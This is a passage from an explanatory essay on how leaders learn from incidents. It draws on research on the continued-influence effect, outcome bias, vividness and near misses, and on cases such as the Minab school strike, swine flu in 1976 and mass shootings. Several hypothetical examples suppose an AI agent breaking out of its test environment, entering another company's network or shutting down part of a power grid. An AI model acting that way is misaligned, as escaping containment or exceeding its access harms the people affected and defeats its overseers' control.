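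Some official claims deserve more belief than others. The officials who told The New York Times that the United States had hit the school took some risk by contradicting the president, so they are more believable on that point. Saying that AI was not to blame was much less risky for them. On the present evidence, the outdated entry and the decision to bypass the warnings explain the strike well. AI's effect on the pace is another plausible cause, but nobody has measured it.

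### Immediate, contributing and organisational causes

Much of the argument about Minab is between people answering different questions. An *immediate cause* is the last failure before the harm. Here it was an approved strike on the coordinates of a school that had been wrongly identified as a military building. A *contributing cause* makes the immediate one more likely or harder to catch. The analyst's stranded note and the bypassed warnings are contributing causes, and so is the pace of the campaign if it shortened the checks. An *organisational cause* is a lasting feature of the institution that allowed the other causes to develop and persist.

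Minab may have had several causes of the last kind. The main target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder, and its automated replacement is years late. Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, calls targeting a moribund career field that declined over two decades of counterterrorism.

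Others blame more recent choices. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press article published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, which then stopped updating its lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that forces must not hit. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, sees the strike as the kind of mistake that the earlier policies aimed to prevent. The cuts may have removed a chance to catch the error, but they didn't create it. The building's label was wrong years before the cuts, and a former branch chief at the office said that people already knew the no-strike list was out of date when he worked there.

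In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor writes that there was no AI to speak of at the time and that investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. Crootof calls automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's conclusions, a primary cause. By her account, the ship's combat system had marked the airliner as a fighter jet, and the crew believed it despite contradictory data. These explanations describe the event at different levels and can both be true, but people will draw different lessons from them. A navy that stops at "human error" will retrain its crews and may never examine the information its combat system gave them.

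### Why a corrected explanation keeps its influence

Even a leader who accepts a correction may go on reasoning from the original claim. Psychologists call this the *continued-influence effect*. In Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert's classic experiment, published in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), people read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. When asked about the fire, many readers still drew on the paint and gas in their answers. They did so about as often when the correction immediately followed the claim as when it came later in the story.

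Readers relied much less on the paint and gas when the messages also supplied a different explanation for the fire. People seem to prefer a discredited cause to a gap in the story, and "AI did not choose the school" leaves such a gap. An adviser who has to correct a minister should therefore add at once that an old database entry still listed the building as a naval facility, and that a note about the change never reached the database.

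Warning people about the effect helps less. In *Explicit Warnings Reduce but Do Not Eliminate the Continued Influence of Misinformation in Memory* (2010), Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and David Tang found that explaining the effect to readers in detail before the story began weakened it. Adding an alternative cause weakened it further but did not eliminate it.

Estimates of how much a false belief persists after a correction vary widely. *Debunking* (Chan and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 samples with 6,878 people and found a persistence effect of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations, which is large by the norms of psychology. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 people and found a correlation of −0.05, equivalent to about a tenth of a standard deviation.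 The two reviews drew on different sets of experiments, which probably explains much of the gap. A forecaster should expect a correction to remove most of a false belief in some audiences and little of it in others.

Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections work less well if people have heard the false claim several times, if it came from a credible source or if time has passed. Corrections work better when they fit the audience's worldview. At Minab, critics of military AI had eleven days to repeat their explanation before The New York Times reported the preliminary findings, and the correction came from anonymous officials.

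Trust also affects whether people accept a correction. During the 2003 Iraq war, Lewandowsky and colleagues asked people in the United States, Australia and Germany about news items that the media had published and then retracted (*Memory for Fact, Fiction, and Misinformation*, 2005). Americans tended to keep believing items they knew had been retracted, while Australians and Germans, who were more suspicious of the official reasons for the war, discounted such items. With Minab, suspicion has the opposite effect, because people who distrust the Pentagon have a reason to reject its denial.

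This makes the effect hard to identify outside a laboratory. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* treats official silence about Maven's part in the strike as good evidence that Maven was involved. Truthdig's *Release the Minab Report* asks in its subtitle whether Grok, a different company's model, helped to kill the children. Suspicion of AI had persisted after suspicion of one particular system faded, much as the belief that a fake recording decided Slovakia's 2023 election has persisted despite doubts about its effect. But these writers may never have believed the correction, and distrust of an unpublished inquiry isn't a failure of memory.

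### Judging a decision by how it turned out

People also tend to rate the same decision as worse when it happens to end badly, which is called *outcome bias*. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a physician recommends a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Some descriptions ended with the patient recovering and others with his death, but the physician knew the same things in both. Students rated the decision more highly when the patient lived. The students whom the researchers asked about outcomes felt that they should not take them into account, but they still did.

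In the original experiment, each student saw both endings. Aiyer and colleagues repeated it in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) with nearly 700 people who each saw only one ending. The two groups' ratings differed by about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

If CNN's sources are right, commanders bypassed warnings about targets across Iran. Many of the first day's other strikes probably relied on equally old intelligence but hit what the planners meant to hit. Commanders approved those strikes no more carefully than the one that hit the school, but those strikes will attract much less attention. An inquiry that looks only at the school can discipline whoever approved its coordinates without changing the practice of bypassing warnings. To find out how dangerous the practice is, investigators would have to count every target that carried such a warning and check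 how many had changed use.

Outcomes do carry some information. The strike at Minab is evidence that the database was worse than its users believed. By contrast, the patient's death in the experiments revealed nothing new about the risk, because everyone knew it in advance. Whether the commanders acted reasonably depends on what they knew that morning, and the ignored warnings are better evidence of that than the deaths are.

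### Questions to ask before accepting a cause

1. What usually causes this kind of harm? Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA relied on outdated maps. Mistakes like Minab were happening long before Maven, so the starting estimate for a failure of people and records should be high.

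2. What did the AI system do in this particular case? Maven supported almost all of the American strikes in Iran. Learning that it also supported this one is therefore almost no evidence that it caused the error. The useful records are those that show where the target came from, what the software added and who approved it.

3. Would this source have told the same story if it were false? Suppose a senator thinks there is a 40% chance that AI mislabelled the school, and officials then call this unlikely. If they would do so with probability 0.9 when AI was innocent and 0.6 when it was guilty, her estimate should fall only to 31%. Suppose she then learns that the wrong label was years old, and judges this eight times as likely if AI was innocent. Her estimate should fall to about 5%. A dated record can move her much further than a denial.

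4. Which level of cause is missing from the account? "The software failed" and "an officer made a mistake" are both places where an inquiry can stop too early. It is worth asking who gains if it stops there, and whether the investigator is independent of them.

5. What evidence is still to come, and what would it change? A leader who has to speak before the inquiry ends can call the cause provisional and name the finding that would change her mind. For Minab, that could be a log showing that Maven had moved the building up the list, or that reviewers had only seconds to check it. She should write this down, like her starting estimate, before the report appears.

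## Estimating how alarming an incident will seem

After roughly estimating how strong a reaction an incident justifies, an adviser has to predict how strongly a minister will feel about it, which can be very different. A famous victim makes an incident more frightening without making the next one more likely, and a near miss can leave people calmer than before, even if only luck prevented a disaster. Psychologists have measured several of these effects, and some are smaller than most people think.

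### Fame, familiar stories and the sense of frequency

*Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) is the classic demonstration that publicity distorts people's sense of frequency. Participants heard recorded lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, and in others the sexes were swapped. Of the 99 people asked whether their list contained more men or more women, 80 wrongly picked the sex with the famous names. Other listeners, who tried to write down the names afterward, remembered an average of 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the rest.

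A minister probably remembers an incident at OpenAI or Google better than one at a freight company she has never heard of. She may therefore conclude that well-known developers have more incidents, even if they have slightly fewer. The experiment shows that fame can make a slightly smaller group seem larger, but because its lists were almost evenly split, it doesn't show that 19 famous names would have seemed to outnumber 60 obscure ones.

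A better-known experiment in the same paper calls for more caution. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Words that start with K come to mind more easily than words with K in third place, and 105 people chose the first position for most of the letters, although all five are more common in the third. The researchers had picked them from the eight consonants that are more common in third place. For most other consonants, judging by ease of recall would have given the right answer. Tversky and Kahneman call ease of recall a valid clue to frequency in general, because common things are usually easier to remember. It misleads when publicity doesn't match frequency, as happened with self-driving cars in California.

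Familiar associations also distort memory. Tversky and Kahneman describe work by Chapman in which people saw various pairs of words equally often, but later thought they had seen "lion" with "tiger" more often than "lion" with "eggs". In a follow-up, untrained judges looked at patients' drawings alongside diagnoses and greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients drew peculiar eyes. The judges still believed the two went together even when the true correlation was negative. Decades of films have paired intelligent machines with rebellion, so officials will probably find it easier to remember incidents where an AI system seemed to defy its makers than incidents where it misread a column of figures, and will probably overestimate how common the first kind is.

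Timing may matter as well, though the evidence conflicts. Jervis expected ten mishaps in a week to change a leader's views more than the same ten spread over two years. Yet in memory experiments that Tversky and Kahneman cite, words seemed more frequent when their repetitions were further apart. Both could be right, since a burst of bad news might make a minister rethink her views and still leave her with a low estimate of the number of incidents. But the word lists in those experiments lasted only minutes, so they are weak evidence about two years of politics.

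### How much vividness adds

In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence on whether vivid information influences people more than dull information, and judged that the effect was "weak if existent at all". *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) is a meta-analysis of 43 later experiments on 7,575 people. Each experiment randomly assigned people to a vivid or a plain version of a message. The vivid version might have a photograph instead of a scientific diagram, or a personal story instead of neutral information.

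On average, the vivid versions shifted people's attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and their intentions to act by 0.39. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. Suppose half of the officials who read a plain account of an AI incident favour a ban. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.31 means that about 62% of those who read a vivid account would favour it. A shift of 0.39 in intentions would raise the share who plan to vote for the ban from 50% to about 65%.

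Those figures may be too high. When Blondé and Girandola removed the most extreme results, the averages fell to 0.17 and 0.22, which would raise the 50% to only 57% and 59%. Their test for missing unpublished studies narrowly failed to reach statistical significance (p = 0.07 and 0.09), and they concluded that publication bias was unlikely. But their plots were lopsided in the way missing studies would cause, so some inflation seems possible. A reasonable forecast is that vividness will persuade an extra 7 to 15 people in every hundred. That could decide a close committee vote, but it will rarely be enough to alarm an indifferent parliament.

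The results also varied widely between experiments. In one, people who heard a concrete version of a recorded editorial agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract version, perhaps because the details distracted them from the argument. Vividness had a weaker effect on attitudes when the topic was negative, as AI incidents are. About half of the attitude results came from commercial messages, which are very unlike a briefing on a fatal accident.

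Many people still think vivid cases are decisive, perhaps because vivid messages seem more persuasive than they are. Blondé and Girandola cite two experiments in which people rated a vivid message as more persuasive than a plain one, although it had not changed their attitudes any more. An adviser who is shocked by a video may likewise overestimate how much it will sway the minister.

Everybody in these experiments received the message, so the experiments could not measure whether vividness helps a message reach people. Ministers never hear of most incidents. If striking footage raises a minister's chance of hearing about an incident from 10% to 80%, it makes the incident eight times as likely to influence her, even if the footage adds little once she is paying attention. Forecasters should therefore give vividness a lot of weight when predicting which incidents will reach the cabinet, and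 much less when predicting what the cabinet will conclude.

### Stories against statistics

A minister often has to weigh one terrible case against reassuring statistics. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) is a meta-analysis of 61 papers that compared anecdotes with statistics. Statistics persuaded people more when emotional engagement was low, but anecdotes persuaded them more when it was high, as with a severe threat, a health problem or something that affected them personally.

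Suppose a hospital's AI system misses a child's meningitis and the child dies, although the system has an excellent record across 40,000 patients. Freling and colleagues' result suggests that the child's story will influence a minister more than the record will. If a system with a similar record sends containers to the wrong port, and a manager tells the minister how he lost a week's business, the error rate will probably influence her more than the manager's story. What counts as "affecting oneself" is less clear for a politician. A scandal that threatens her job might engage her as much as a threat to her health, but that is a guess.

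*The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), a meta-analysis of research on health messages, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. This is hard to reconcile with Freling and colleagues, who found that stories do better on health issues. This may be because the balance depends on both the emotion and the outcome, so that averaging over one hides the effect of the other. Blondé and Girandola offer some support for the finding on intentions, since personal testimony moved intentions more than other kinds of vividness did, although only five comparisons tested it.

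If the split between belief and intention holds for politicians, the hospital minister could accept that such deaths are very rare and still order the system withdrawn. An adviser who asked her only how large she thought the risk was would conclude that she had not overreacted. It is better to also ask her what she plans to do.

### Reading about a rare event and never having met one

People also treat a rare danger differently depending on how they learned about it. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev offered students a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses slightly more on average, 3.2 points. Of the students who read this description, 36% took the gamble. Other students saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to learn what it did before choosing. Of these students, 72%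 took the gamble. Psychologists call this difference the *description–experience gap*.

Small samples often miss rare events, which explains much of the result. The students who had to explore typically pressed the buttons only about 15 times in all, and someone who presses the risky one seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss. People also tend to give recent results more weight, so even those who met the loss early may have discounted it by the time they chose. But reading the description draws everyone's attention to the rare loss, and people then often give it more weight than its probability warrants.

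Small samples can also mislead every member of an experienced group. Suppose twenty officials have each managed an automated system for ten years, and each system has a 5% chance of a serious failure every year. About twelve officials will never have seen a failure. About six will have seen one, which suggests a rate of 10%, and the other two will have seen at least two. The average of their experiences is close to the true rate, but each official's own experience suggests a rate that is too low or too high. The twelve who have seen no failures have reason to feel safe, and they will be the majority if the group votes.

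Surveys outside the laboratory fit this pattern. *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 871 residents of flood-prone areas, conducted when the hurricane threatened Florida in 2019. In the two most consistent relationships, residents tended to see a higher risk if their homes had flooded before, or if their friends and family thought they ought to prepare for floods. The first relationship may be partly because previously flooded homes are in more dangerous places, although the researchers also took official flood zones into account.

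One would expect a civil servant who has used an AI agent every day for a year without trouble to be calmer than a minister who has only read about agents. The experiments don't fully support this comparison, because their written descriptions gave exact probabilities and newspapers seldom do. A minister who reads about a break-in learns that such events are possible but has to guess how common they are, and fame and familiar stories influence her guess. Her higher estimate may still be closer to the truth than the civil servant's, since a year of trouble-free use is weak evidence of safety.

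### Narrow escapes

Near misses often reassure people. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) described a project manager's decisions to students and to NASA employees and contractors. The mission succeeded in some versions, failed in others, and escaped failure by chance in the rest. Both groups rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and the manager who failed differently from both. In later experiments, people with information about near misses also chose riskier options themselves.

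People respond to hurricanes in the same way. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, asked people whether they would buy flood insurance for a house in a hurricane-prone area. According to ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011), about 100 people took part, split into three groups. One group was told nothing about earlier storms, one read about a near miss the year before, and one read about near misses in each of the past three seasons. People who knew about near misses were less likely to buy insurance. The effect was probably large, because a small difference would have been hard to detect with only about 33 people in each group.

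A second experiment asked people whether they would evacuate before a hurricane, and varied the probability of damage they were given. Information about near misses still had a strong effect, even though a person who already knows the probability learns nothing more about it from a lucky escape.

Leaders are rarely told how likely an incident was to do harm, so a harmless one can legitimately reassure them somewhat. Suppose a minister expects an AI agent to break out of its test environment about once in ten years. She thinks it equally likely that half of all break-outs do serious harm or that a tenth do, which averages to a 30% chance of harm per break-out, or 3% a year. Then an agent breaks out and does no damage. That outcome is more likely if the lower figure is right, so her estimate of the chance of harm per break-out should fall from 30% to about 24%. But if the incident also persuades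 her that break-outs will happen every three years, her estimate of the yearly risk should rise from 3% to about 8%. If she notices only that nobody got hurt, she will miss the more important evidence, which is what the incident suggests about how often break-outs happen.

Whether people find a near miss reassuring depends heavily on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that "did not occur" underestimated later dangers and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that "almost happened" took more precautions. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different levels of expertise.

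The second effect may be smaller than it seems. Dillon's *Close encounters* finds that people given an alarming account of a near miss prepare more than people given a reassuring one. This doesn't show that they prepare more than people who never heard of a near miss. The alarming account may do little more than cancel the false comfort a near miss can give, so a minister may not be frightened even if an adviser conveys it successfully.

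One clue is whether the incident left visible damage. Dillon argues that evidence of harm makes people feel vulnerable, while an escape without damage suggests that the system is resilient. People are reassured when a storm leaves the whole street untouched, but not when it crushes a neighbour's car. The Social Policy Institute at Washington University in St. Louis found a similar reaction in financial records. People who lived just outside a tornado's path also changed their financial behaviour, and the change was larger among those with more unused credit. The institute takes this as a sign of worry about the next tornado, though people with spare credit may just find it easier to act on the same worry.

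In 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died, which the nuclear industry took as proof that its safety systems worked. But there were plenty of visible signs of danger, and much of the public saw a serious accident. When an AI agent enters another company's network and leaves without damaging anything, there is nothing comparable to show on television, which may be one reason officials paid little attention to some of the early cases.

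Hurricane Dorian gave researchers a real near miss to study. Forecasters had expected the Category 5 storm to hit Florida, but it never made landfall there. De Wolf and colleagues surveyed 255 of the same households again a few months later and found that they worried less about flooding than they had during the threat. People naturally relax once a storm has gone, so this drop doesn't show that the lucky escape itself made them complacent. Showing that would have required a comparison group that had no such escape, or a record of how worried the same people were before Dorian appeared. The experiments remain the better evidence for the effect. The survey shows only that worry in the week of an incident is a poor guide to worry a few months later.

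Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of a disaster. As with the hospital minister, a minister's decisions may therefore change even if her estimate does not. She may tell a committee that the chance of a catastrophe is still 2%, but have become more willing to approve the next risky project.

Tinsley writes that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses from which organisations could have learned. That is a good reason to investigate near misses, but it doesn't show that any particular near miss was a warning. Investigators look for near misses after a disaster and usually find some, but they don't search the records of organisations where nothing went wrong.

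### The swine flu campaign of 1976

A danger that never arrives can also alarm leaders. Early in 1976 a swine influenza virus spread among soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. Doctors confirmed 13 cases, and blood tests suggested more than 200 soldiers had caught it. Scientists believed the virus was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which had killed more than half a million Americans. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate the whole country.

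The epidemic never came. Vaccinations began in October, and more than 40 million people had been vaccinated by 16 December. The government suspended the campaign that day because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare condition that can cause paralysis. Later research estimated the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

Manufacturing a vaccine could have been reasonable even after only one death. If officials had put the chance of an epidemic at 5%, and had expected one to kill 100,000 people without a vaccine, they would have expected 5,000 deaths on average, which is ample reason to make one. The decision to manufacture it is therefore not clear evidence that they overlearned from one death and a frightening precedent. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who wrote a history of the affair at the government's request, identified a more specific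 mistake: officials tied the decision to make the vaccine to the decision to use it, and failed to plan when they would reconsider. By the summer the virus had not spread beyond Fort Dix, which should have made officials less alarmed. They could have stored the vaccine and waited for a second outbreak.

The campaign also produced a scare in the opposite direction. In October three elderly people died soon after being vaccinated at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and several states stopped vaccinating. Yet if 5% of an age group dies each year, about 137 people in every million will die on any given day, vaccinated or not. It is easier to picture three deaths at one clinic than to calculate how many deaths to expect by coincidence. The same problem will arise for any AI system with enough users, because some of them will die shortly after using it.

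The evidence that a false alarm makes people ignore the next warning is weaker than the saying about crying wolf suggests, though many officials fear this effect. Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of South Carolina residents in 1996, some of whom had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to leave. But leaving home for a few days is a small disruption, and those residents could see that the hurricane was real. Swine flu was a more serious mistake about a less visible threat, so politicians may find it harder to forgive a false alarm about AI that resembles it.

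### How far these results apply to officials

Students made up 81% of the samples in the vividness experiments, and few participants in any of this research have run a government department. The near-miss results are the most likely to apply to officials, because technical expertise evidently doesn't remove the effect. NASA staff judged the lucky manager much as the students did, and Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports that experts in risk analysis and natural disasters also chose less flood insurance after a near miss. But those experts were answering questions about imaginary storms, without the staff and legal duties that come with a real decision.

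High stakes do not necessarily make people careful. Tversky and Kahneman found that paying people for correct answers made no difference in the letter task. They also mention six editors of a student publication who wrongly thought that more words in their own writing began with "re" than ended with it. Small payments are very different from the prospect of losing office, but these results are a reason to doubt that a minister will think more clearly merely because more is at stake.

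The vividness results are harder to apply to ministers. In the few experiments that reported people's ages, vividness had more influence on the intentions of older participants, so ministers might be more susceptible than students. But that finding rests on six results, and age is not the same as political experience. A minister who hears several tragic stories a week may have grown used to them, or may have learned to look for the one that voters will remember.

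A politician may also support a ban because voters are frightened, even if she privately thinks the risk is small. Forecasters therefore need separate estimates of how alarmed politicians and the public will be. The experiments are a better guide to the public's alarm than to politicians', because their participants were mostly ordinary people who, like most voters, had only a short account of the danger and no adviser to question it.

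Governments also decide in groups. Dillon says researchers still need to find out which experience prevails in discussion when some decision-makers have had an escape that made them feel safe and others have had one that made them feel vulnerable. If one minister's department recovered from an AI failure within an hour and another's came within minutes of a fatal one, the experiments can predict how each minister will feel before a cabinet meeting, but not what they will agree on.

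## Predicting which lesson a leader will draw and how long it will last

Two ministers can be equally alarmed by an incident and want opposite laws. The law each wants depends mostly on what she wanted before the incident, and whether she gets it depends on her office, her party and timing. Much of the best evidence comes from American legislators. Hurricanes and mass shootings hit only some districts, so researchers can compare legislators whose districts were hit with the rest.

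### Hurricanes and members of Congress

Jervis expected people to learn more from events they live through than from events they read about. Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini (2019), in *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, tested something close to this on the US House of Representatives. They counted the "green" bills, mostly proposals for stricter emissions rules, that each member sponsored or co-sponsored every year, and checked whether the number rose after a hurricane hit the member's district. Because a hurricane's path is hard to predict, and the comparison accounts for lasting differences between districts and national swings in interest, the storm is the most likely explanation for any remaining change.

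The 2019 version covered 1989 to 2014. *Online Appendix to "Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability"* (2025) extends the data to 2020 and finds that members put their names to about 0.17 more green bills in the year after a hurricane hit their district, against an average of 1.05. That is a 16% increase, but only one more signature for every six such members, and the average member in the earlier data signed more than 100 bills a year. Among members from neighbouring districts, the increase was only 0.05 bills, which could easily be chance. If AI incidents work the same way, a failure at a hospital will influence the member whose district includes it much more than her colleagues.

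The effect seems to last. In the 2019 version, members were still supporting more green bills four years after a storm, though the estimates become less certain with each year. Surveys from 2014 and 2016 suggest that a hurricane also made voters in the district more favourable to climate regulation, but for less than two years.

Most of the extra bills came from members who were politically secure or already agreed with them. In the 2019 version, members in safe seats accounted for the whole effect. The effect was also stronger among long-serving members and those who had often voted for environmental laws. Republicans responded a little, but less than Democrats. Carlos Curbelo, a Republican who represented the Florida Keys, introduced a bill to tax greenhouse gases in June 2018, after Hurricane Irma damaged the Keys in September 2017. Mario Díaz-Balart, another Florida Republican, still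 complained of "false narratives" about warming and hurricanes, E&E News reported in *Hurricanes do little to move Republicans on climate*. Storms evidently made sympathetic members more active, but there is little sign that they converted sceptics.

The two versions differ on how much this hurts a politician at the next election. In the 2019 version, each green bill that a member supported after a hurricane seemed to reduce their vote share by 1.7 percentage points. In the 2025 appendix, the drop is 0.6 points, which could be chance. Donations from individuals fall by about 7% for each bill, perhaps because donors follow single issues more closely than voters do. The researchers warn that none of these effects is necessarily causal, since a member who expects to win easily may choose different bills from one who might lose.

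In 2019, the researchers argued that hurricanes had permanently changed members' beliefs, because politicians who only wanted votes would not persist with something that lost them votes. The smaller vote penalty weakens that argument. The appendix also finds that tornadoes have about the same effect as hurricanes, although the 2019 version found no effect and treated tornadoes as events that people don't associate with climate change. Perhaps any destructive storm gives members a good occasion to promote a cause they already support, which is the safer assumption for a forecaster.

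### Leaders who feared a nuclear war

The hurricane data record only that a storm hit the district, so some members may have been in Washington at the time. The political scientist Michael Cohen studied leaders who were much closer to disaster. In *When Proliferation Causes Peace* (2017), he argues that acquiring nuclear weapons often makes leaders reckless at first, and that they become cautious after personally fearing an imminent nuclear war.

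His main cases are the Soviet Union and Pakistan. Nikita Khrushchev began threatening West Berlin in 1958 and put missiles in Cuba in 1962, but after the Cuban crisis he avoided such confrontations. In 1999, Pervez Musharraf commanded Pakistan's army when it sent troops across the line dividing Kashmir. He led the country when it nearly went to war with India in 2001 and 2002, and he agreed to a ceasefire in Kashmir in 2003.

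Both men had survived a near miss. Near misses often reassure people, but a leader who has spent days expecting a nuclear war is more likely to remember it as a disaster that almost happened. By the same logic, a minister who spent a night on the phone while an AI agent shut down part of the power grid should become more cautious than a successor who reads that engineers restored power by morning.

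Other changes could explain much of the caution. The Cuban crisis showed Khrushchev how far behind the United States he was in long-range missiles. Musharraf was under heavy American pressure after September 2001, and militants tried to kill him twice in December 2003. Caution is also easier to define for a nuclear power, which can avoid starting a crisis. A frightened minister may want to restrict AI systems, or to build better ones before a rival does, and Cohen's argument gives no basis for predicting which.

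### Biden and the deepfakes of Biden

Bruce Reed, President Joe Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen AI-made fake images of himself and his dog before he signed a long executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Biden had also heard voice cloning, which can imitate a person from a few seconds of recorded speech. Reed added that the president had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, at Camp David and had found plenty more to worry about.

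A *deepfake* (an AI-made image, recording or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not) is about as personal as an AI incident can be for its target. The order's instruction to the Commerce Department to develop guidance on labelling AI-made content fits that experience. But the order also required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety-test results, and seeing a fake picture of a dog would not lead someone to that idea.

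The dates make it unlikely that the film caused the executive order. The White House had published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022. The film opened in American cinemas on 12 July 2023, and nine days later the White House announced voluntary promises from seven AI companies and said it was already developing an executive order. The film may have made Biden more impatient, but his officials had been working on AI for a long time. Reed was also promoting the order when he told the story. He would probably have told it whether the film had changed Biden's mind or merely entertained him, so the story is weak evidence that Biden learned anything from the film.

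Whatever Biden had learned, the policy depended on his party keeping the presidency. Donald Trump had campaigned on a platform that promised to repeal the order, and he revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Forecasters therefore need separate estimates of how long a leader will hold a belief and how long the resulting policy will survive.

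### The same shooting, opposite laws

When an issue already divides the parties, an incident can push policy in either direction. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, found that state legislators introduce 15% more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting in their state. Mass shootings account for a small share of gun deaths, but the researchers roughly estimate that it would take about 125 deaths in individual gun homicides to prompt as many bills as one death in a mass shooting. Television may be part of the reason, since each extra hour of gun-related news after a shooting was associated with 13% more bills. But deadlier shootings also get more coverage, and the researchers could not fully separate the two.

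Luca and colleagues are careful not to call this an overreaction, although it looks like overlearning from vivid events. They point out that where politics is usually deadlocked, a shooting may create an opening for changes that people already wanted.

In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of new laws that loosened gun restrictions rose by 115% in the year after a shooting. The researchers found no significant increase in laws that tightened restrictions, whichever party was in control, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. Shootings that killed ten or more people seemed to produce tighter laws under both parties, but that finding is based on only 11 cases.

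Florida both tightened and loosened its gun laws after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland in February 2018. Its Republican legislature first raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21. The next year it allowed teachers to carry guns in class. Chuck Brannan, a Republican legislator, said of the change, "It allows the good guys to stop the bad."

Brannan could accept every fact about the shooting and still reach this view. If he already believed that armed teachers deter killers, then evidence that schools are in danger was a reason to arm more teachers. Similarly, two senators could agree completely about what happened in an AI-assisted attack on a hospital's computers, yet one may want the government to license powerful models while the other wants hospitals to get easier access to the same models for defense. Knowing which remedies a leader already believes in helps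 more in predicting the direction of the lesson than knowing how dangerous she thinks AI is.

### Whether individual legislators change their positions

Legislatures can take up more bills after a shooting without any legislator changing position. In *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, Chen and Kappelman (2025) used the votes of 1,864 state legislators in six states between 2011 and 2022 to score each legislator's support for gun control from −1 to 1. They then checked whether legislators' scores changed after a shooting in their district. Across 28 shootings, the scores did not change on average.

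In California, the average shift was −0.023, with a margin of error of about 0.13 either way, so the study could have missed a moderate change, though probably not a large one. The average Democrat and the average Republican were 0.70 apart before the shootings, and even the largest shift within the margin of error would be only about a fifth of that gap.

Some individual shootings were followed by sharp changes in the affected legislators' support for gun control, which rose after the 2021 shootings in Atlanta and fell after the 2019 shooting in El Paso. But each of these estimates depends on only one or two legislators, so the change may have more to do with them than with the shooting.

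Chen and Kappelman also interviewed five current and former California legislators who had represented districts with a mass shooting. Most of them thought they had responded strongly, but their votes do not show this. One reason is that a Democrat who already votes for every restriction cannot vote for more. Party discipline may be another. A Republican recalled being told that every tweet about gun control would cost the party a million dollars in the next election. The researchers could not confirm the threat, but they found that this legislator posted nothing about gun policy for 181 days after the shooting.

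The two studies used different states and years, so they are not strictly comparable. The simplest way to reconcile them is that a shooting changes what a legislature debates more than it changes what its members think. It is therefore best to start a forecast with the people who control the agenda. A committee chair who already has a bill can use an incident to advance it, while a backbencher who has changed her mind may never get a vote on her proposal.

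Many legislators have little record on AI, and the parties' positions on it are less fixed than their positions on guns, so an AI incident can shape opinions more than a shooting can. Once a party adopts a position on AI, its members' reactions to incidents should become easier to predict.

### How politicians read unwelcome evidence

*Motivated reasoning* means judging evidence by whether its conclusion suits you. It differs from having a firm prior belief. A minister who is 95% sure that AI agents are safe should still become slightly less sure after an agent breaks out, but a motivated minister may misread the incident report or find in it a reason to become more confident.

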